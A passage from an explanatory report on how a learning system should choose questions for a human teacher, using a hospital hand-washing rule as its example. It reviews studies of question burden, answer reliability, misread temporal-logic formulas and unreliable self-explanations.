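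*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In its example, the learner must guess two independent facts and can ask about only one. The first is equally likely to be true or false, so asking about it yields one bit of information, but a wrong guess does very little harm. The second is probably false, so asking about it yields less information, but a wrong guess does serious harm. If the second has a 10% chance of being true and an error about it is 100 times as harmful, asking about the first reduces the expected loss by only one-twentieth as much as asking about the second, even though it yields more information.

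A learner can instead value each question by how much the answer would improve its decisions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the reward it can expect from acting after it hears the answer, and accounts for the cost of asking. This requires the designer to specify how good or bad each outcome would be. It also ties the questions to a particular task, so answers that help a delivery robot may not help a learner that later has to judge the nurses' conduct.

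*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines information gain relative to how the learner will use what it learns. It proposes choosing the type of feedback that guarantees the largest gain, whatever the person answers.

Looking only one question ahead can also be a mistake. *AFABench* (2025) describes a case with eight possible labels in which a learner always asks the question with the highest immediate gain. It may succeed with its first question, but in the worst case it has to search every block of features in each of three successive stages. On the ward, asking whether the nurse has been trained on this room's rules gives no information about the rules themselves, so a learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask, even though her answer would show how far to trust everything she says next.

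## How many questions can people answer, and how reliable are the answers?

The comparison of gains and drawbacks used assumed figures for how much effort a question takes and how often the nurse answers wrongly. Several studies have measured this effort by having people teach robots or computers. Others show when people's answers are likely to be wrong.

### How demanding different questions feel

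*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching a computer. Half of the 144 participants worked with a simulated lunar lander, and the other half with captions for photographs.

| Kind of teaching | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give a video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Do the same for a caption |
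| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a video | Mark the parts of the photograph that best support a caption |

Each participant answered five questions of each kind and rated how much mental effort the questions took. The researchers also timed the answers and asked people to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest the main task is taking up more of a person's attention.

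In both tasks, people rated evaluating as the most effortful and most frustrating, and it took them the longest. Koppol and colleagues class corrections as a form of evaluating, but their participants only marked the best part and changed nothing. So the result doesn't show how hard it would be for a nurse to say what she should have done.

In the lander task, people rated comparing two videos as harder than giving a verdict on one, and comparing took them longer. The learner described earlier asked for about two comparisons for each verdict it avoided, so it would have made more work for these people. They presumably spent some of the extra time watching the second video. With captions, which people can read at a glance, the difference in time was not significant.

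The two measures of mental load gave conflicting results. People rated marking parts of a photograph as the hardest kind of question, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that participants spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to watch the circle. The study measured performance by speed and confidence, not by whether the answers were right.

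### How long an answer takes

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed 18 people as they taught three kitchen skills to a humanoid robot called Simon. For pouring cereal, the robot made a movement and asked whether it could pour like that. For adding salt, it asked for a demonstration from a new starting position. For pouring a drink, it asked about features of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

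| Question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a movement | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| New demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Feature of the task | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

People gave verdicts quickly, but they had to watch the robot perform first. The average answer time for feature questions includes five occasions when the experimenter had to repeat the question; without those, it was 4.1 seconds. Ten of the 18 people ranked verdicts as the easiest to give, though the differences in ranking were not significant. Each kind of question always went with the same skill, so the skills may account for some of the differences.

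On the ward, a demonstration given as quickly as the rule allows was as informative as a reliable verdict. At these speeds, the demonstration would take nearly twice as long, so the verdict is the better choice if only time matters.

The short answers sometimes left out a condition. Of the 18 participants, 17 answered the requests for a verdict with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for the feature questions. Some explained afterwards that they had not trusted the robot to understand anything longer. One had said yes but added in the questionnaire that this would work only for a full box of cereal. A learner looking for exceptions needs these conditions, so it should tell the nurse that she can answer "it depends", and then ask what it depends on.

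Cakmak and Thomaz also watched 12 people learn tasks from videos and question an experimenter. The learners asked an average of 41 questions each in about 25 minutes. 82% of the questions concerned a feature of the task, such as whether it mattered how they held a block, and 14% asked for a verdict. On this evidence, a person in the learner's place would probably ask the nurse, "Does it matter that you were carrying something?"

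### When people want to be asked

An earlier study with the same robot looked at timing. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach Simon simple concepts using paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square. Each person taught the robot in four sessions:

- In one session, it asked nothing.
- In another, it asked a question after every example.
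- In another, it asked only when the last example had taught it nothing or when few informative examples remained.
- In another, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When the robot asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much the robot had learned. Questions significantly improved the results, but the rule for when to ask them made no significant difference. The session without questions always came first and each rule was used with a different concept, so practice and the choice of concept may have affected these comparisons.

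People cared about when the robot asked questions. Some felt bombarded when it asked after every example, while one liked not having to think. When participants had to choose between the two more restrained approaches, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions and one-third preferred to let the robot choose when to ask. On the ward, the learner could tell the nurse that it has a question about her visit and let her decide when to hear it.

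People could ignore the robot's questions, and they ignored a larger share when it asked less often. This may be because more of those questions were pointless. The robot could request a change to only one shape at a time, so it sometimes asked about an example it already understood in order to reach a useful one. When the robot chose when to ask, most of the questions people ignored were about examples it already understood. A nurse might similarly stop answering a learner that asked pointless questions, such as whether she may enter after washing.

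### Predicting the burden of a question

*What am I allowed to do here?* describes its limit of three questions per location for the robot Pepper as arbitrary. Three questions took about ten seconds, but an experimenter typed the answers, so the study didn't measure whether a fourth question would annoy people.

The limit did have a drawback. Pepper visited ten locations of five types and knew six actions, so 30 questions could have covered every combination of action and location type. Because Pepper chose its questions at random, it never asked about six of the combinations.

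A learner could instead estimate the burden of each question. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) did this in *To Ask or Not To Ask* for a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. They first collected workload ratings from 14 people with limited mobility, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. A simulated robot interrupted the participants every minute or two, sometimes while they were adding numbers or transcribing a video. It asked them to choose from a list, draw a box around a piece of food, or explain why it had failed to pick up the food.

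From these ratings, the researchers built a model that adds up the effects of recent questions:

predicted workload = γ × initial workload + effects of recent questions + constant

The model learns the constant γ and the effect of each question from the data. The effects depend on how hard the question was, what form the answer took, and what else the person was doing.

The robot then compares the predicted workload with the risk of choosing badly. Suppose its best way of picking up a slice of banana might succeed as little as 45% of the time, while its second-best way might succeed as much as 75% of the time. The gap is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The robot asks for help if this gap is larger than the predicted workload times a weight the designer chooses.

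In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, this robot picked up food 26% more successfully than a robot that never asked. It increased people's workload 47% less than one that always asked. In most trials, it asked about the banana and handled the carrot and melon without asking.

The predictions depend heavily on whose ratings the model uses. In simulations, the robot asked about 87% of foods when it used ratings from people without limitations, but only 33% when it used ratings from people with limited mobility and the therapists. Similarly, a model based on office workers might make poor predictions about nurses on a busy ward.

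The order of requests may matter too. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou and Eiben (2025) had 26 people use a joystick to give a simulated robot arm ten demonstrations. Half received requests that progressed from easy situations to hard ones, and the rest received requests for whatever situations the robot was most uncertain about. The easy-to-hard order reduced the median time by about 60% and the median number of failed attempts from 11 to 5. However, the easy situations started close to the goal, so those demonstrations were shorter, and the recorded time included the robot's own training.

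Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but Hou and Eiben suspect that the awkward joystick hid any difference. Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group could describe how the robot was choosing its requests, compared with one of 13 in the other. A learner on the ward could make its choices similarly easy to follow by starting with what the nurse did and changing one circumstance at a time.

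None of these studies supports a general limit on the number of questions, because the researchers never kept asking until people's answers got worse or people refused to continue. The sessions also took place in laboratories or online, with volunteers who had set aside time for them.

The ward example needs few questions. At 17.4 seconds per verdict, the three-case sequence takes less than a minute, while the 60 random checks described earlier would take about 17 minutes. If there are 20 entries a day and nurses forget to wash on 5% of them, the learner would see about one violation a day. It could ask about each violation without taking much of anyone's time, unless the same nurse was responsible for most of them.

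### Cases that people cannot judge

People's answers can become less reliable when a learner chooses the cases that would teach it most. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Lang and Baum to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people to label images. The algorithm searched for the boundary between one digit and another, so it typically generated images like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled these very inconsistently, so the attempt failed.

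Angluin and colleagues add that this is normal, because people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. The images would have been informative if people had known the answers, but the algorithm didn't account for whether they did.

Temporal rules have boundaries of this kind. The nurse may never have thought about an alarm that stops just before she goes in, although her answer would separate two candidate rules. Whether someone delivering equipment on an ordinary day must wash is probably a familiar question, and the answer would also separate two candidate rules. When two cases would be about equally informative, the learner should ask about the more familiar one.

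It should also let the nurse say "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues study a teacher who gives this answer for some cases and answers the rest correctly. In one version of their theory, the learner succeeds if its rule is right wherever the teacher knew the answer, and it may classify the remaining cases either way. This works for the digits, where it hardly matters whether a program reads a meaningless blur as a 5 or a 7, but it works less well for the ward, where a nurse may not know a rule that the hospital enforces.

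A wrong answer can do much more damage than "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues describe a set of concepts for which wrong answers increase the number of questions a learner needs far more than "I don't know" answers do. So a learner should not push an unsure nurse to guess.

### When repeating the question helps

If errors are independent, the learner can ask the same question several times and accept the majority answer. If the nurse answers wrongly 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%.

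But people's errors usually persist. A nurse who wrongly believes that carrying equipment excuses her will give the same answer every time. Angluin and colleagues prove that a learner can still identify any rule that a finite automaton can check, even if an adversary chooses which traces get persistent wrong answers. The time this takes grows with the number and length of those traces. The proof requires correct answers to equivalence questions.

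The learner needs those answers because a persistent error looks the same as an exception. If the nurse always wrongly accepts one particular trace, her verdicts exactly match a rule that makes an exception for that trace. More verdicts from her cannot distinguish the two, so the learner needs another source, and people are bad at judging whole rules.

The learner can sometimes detect a single mistake by asking about related cases. An unwashed entry can occur with both an alarm and equipment, with either one alone, or with neither. Any two of the four original candidate rules differ on at least two of these four cases. If the learner asks about all four and the nurse makes one mistake, her answers will fit none of the candidate rules. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which answer to change.

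Correcting a single mistake takes six questions: one about the entry with both circumstances, one about the entry with neither, and two, worded differently, about each entry with only one. Any two candidate rules then disagree about at least three answers, so after one mistake the true rule still agrees with five of the six answers, and every other candidate agrees with at most four.

The robot in the paper-shapes experiment used a similar method, keeping the hypotheses that agreed with the most labels. This works only if the learner's list of rules is complete. Suppose the real rule is strict, and the nurse's only mistake is to accept her own entry. Her answers then exactly match an exception that requires both an alarm and equipment. The learner will adopt that exception if it is on the list and correct the mistake if it is not.

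### People who need to see more cases

Sometimes people can't answer at first but work out an answer after seeing similar cases. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. She gets stuck on a page selling basketball jerseys, but after seeing a few more like it, she decides how to treat them all and has no difficulty from then on.

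Huang and colleagues model this by giving the person a fixed probability β of reaching a decision each time she sees a new case of the difficult kind. On average, she needs to see 1/β cases. If β is 0.2, that is five cases, but the learner would need to show her 14 for a 95% chance of a decision. The cases must be different, because in the model repeating the same one has no effect.

They prove that a learner can still succeed with such a person, although in the worst case the number of extra questions it needs is proportional to 1/β. If the difficult cases are rare enough, the learner can stop without resolving them and still meet its accuracy target. The proofs assume that the person never changes her mind once she has decided.

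The web pages also differ from the ward because the person sorting them can define the category as she likes, so whatever she decides about jerseys is correct. A nurse may also reach a firm view after thinking about alarms that have just stopped, but she might have made up a rule instead of recalling the hospital's. The learner should therefore note which answers she gave only after hesitating and check those with someone else.

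### Misreading formulas

The learner could show the nurse a formula instead of asking about many cases, but even people with training misread temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic to an audience. Neither the roboticist nor the listeners, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the mistake.

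The researchers surveyed 90 students, then another 57, then 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic. They also asked 11 students to explain their reasoning aloud, to distinguish careless mistakes from misunderstandings. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and said whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas, and the surveyed researchers made errors similar to the students'.

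These surveys used the version of the logic for infinite traces. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the work to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They surveyed three groups of people who knew temporal logic and again found several mistakes, even among experts.

People can misread "until", for example. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) describe two readings of "x until y" in *Eventually, Understanding*. The correct reading allows x to remain true once y becomes true, but a reader may think that x must stop being true at that moment.

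Someone who misread the strict washing rule, "(not enter) W wash", in this way would think the nurse must enter at the same step as she washes. They would then reject {wash}, {enter}, an ordinary visit that follows the rule. If the learner asked them to approve the formula, they might reject a correct rule.

It is therefore not surprising that people have difficulty checking whole specifications. Hurley and colleagues tried to recruit some participants with expertise in formal methods and paid everyone a $2 bonus per correct answer, but accuracy remained low. They also cite a review of ten years of papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on people.

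Roy and Huang designed their learner for users who cannot write temporal logic but can judge whether an episode is acceptable. That assumption is reasonable, but neither their simulated experiments nor the surveys tested it. Survey participants compared traces with formulas, whereas a nurse would compare a described visit with a rule she already knows.

Even then, she may agree too readily, like the participants in the experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann. Koppol and colleagues also note that people who train machines tend to give too much positive feedback. A nurse with the same tendency would accept too many cases, and the learner would infer exceptions that the rule does not have.

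The learner could check for this by asking "Did the entry comply with the rule?" and, later, "Did it break the rule?" A nurse who answers yes to both is probably agreeing out of habit. Suppose she agrees out of habit 20% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, and the entry has a 60% chance of being compliant. If the learner asks only whether it complied, a yes raises that probability to 0.6/0.68, or about 88%. If she also says that it did not break the rule, the learner can be certain that it complied.

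### Explaining one's own behaviour

The learner has further reasons for caution when it asks the nurse why she went in without washing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argue that people often don't know what caused their behaviour and give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

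Other psychologists dispute how much this shows. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that the stockings' position may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair they examined, they were right to say that they had not chosen by position. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report accurately on thoughts they were paying attention to, especially if somebody asks at the time or soon afterwards.

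The nurse's account is therefore likely to be better if she consciously decided not to wash than if she never thought about it. This also gives the learner a reason to ask on the same day, though it should still wait until the emergency is over.

People can also defend opinions they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles and current issues. After people had rated the statements, the researchers used a hidden sticky patch to reverse the meaning of two of them, then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

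Some of them may have trusted the page or hesitated to contradict the researcher, so the experiment does not prove that they had no settled opinions. But it does suggest that reading a recorded answer back to someone is a weak check. If the learner records the nurse's "no" as a "yes" and asks her to explain it, she may explain why the entry was acceptable. The learner should instead ask her to judge the entry again, without telling her what it recorded.

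An invented reason may still contain true information about the rule. For example, a nurse who forgot to follow it may claim she was responding to an alarm, and the rule may allow an exception for alarms. The learner should therefore record her explanation of her conduct separately from what she says the rule permits.

### Excuses and embarrassment

A nurse may know why she did not wash and prefer not to say. The alarm gives her a respectable excuse, especially if she thinks the robot will report her to a manager. She may also say "I forgot" because forgetting may seem less blameworthy than taking a shortcut. Suppose forgetting and taking a shortcut are equally likely, everyone who forgot says so, and half of those who took a shortcut also say they forgot. Hearing "I forgot" then raises the probability that she did forget only from 50% to 67%.

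The learner can compare this explanation with its own records. For example, the nurse might have failed to wash during four of the last five alarms. Forgetfulness is a very poor explanation for this if she forgets 5% of the time. But if alarms make her forget 40% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that she would forget during exactly four of five alarms, so the records don't prove that she is hiding a habit.

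A demonstrator may find it less embarrassing to talk about somebody else. The learner could ask the nurse whether "a nurse" may enter unwashed during an alarm, and not mention her own visit until she has answered. It could also promise not to pass on her answers, provided the hospital will let it keep the promise. Asking about the rule before asking for her reason may also help, because she will not yet have given an excuse that she needs to defend. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on demonstrators who broke a temporal rule.

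To find out whether a whole staff takes the same shortcut, the learner could use randomised response, a survey technique introduced by Stanley Warner in 1965. In one version, each nurse secretly tosses a coin. She says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she ever skips washing because it is a nuisance. A yes reveals little about her, since the coin may have landed heads. If 65% of the nurses say yes and a share p take the shortcut, then 0.5 + 0.5p = 0.65, so p is 30%.

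The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 40 nurses, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to 60%. With 400 nurses, the margin is about 9 points. The method therefore suits a large hospital better than a single ward. It also cannot show why a particular nurse did not wash.

### Checking with other people and other cases

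A colleague has less reason to defend the nurse's conduct and can give a separate opinion about the rule. Suppose the nurse and the colleague are each wrong 10% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is only about 1%. But they may have learned the same mistake from the same trainer. If a shared mistake affects 8% of cases, and each person's total error rate is still 10%, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is about 8%.

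So it is better to ask someone with different training, such as a member of the hospital's infection-control team. That person may know the written rule but not which exceptions the ward accepts. If the answers differ, the learner should keep both and find out whose rule it is supposed to follow, because a majority vote would not settle that.

The learner can also test a stated reason by asking about altered versions of the episode. If the nurse says the alarm excused her from washing, she should accept an unwashed entry with an alarm and no equipment. She should reject one with equipment and no alarm, unless equipment is also an excuse. If she rejects the entry during the alarm, either her reason or that verdict is wrong. If she accepts it, her account of the rule is consistent, but the alarm may still not be why she failed to wash.

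In Peng and colleagues' study, altered episodes helped people who were explaining a machine's behaviour and had nothing to hide. No one has tested whether altered episodes can be used to check a person's account of her own breach, or whether asking a colleague or rewording the case would work. A simple trial could test all three methods on a simulated ward, where the researchers would set the washing rule and so know which answers are right.
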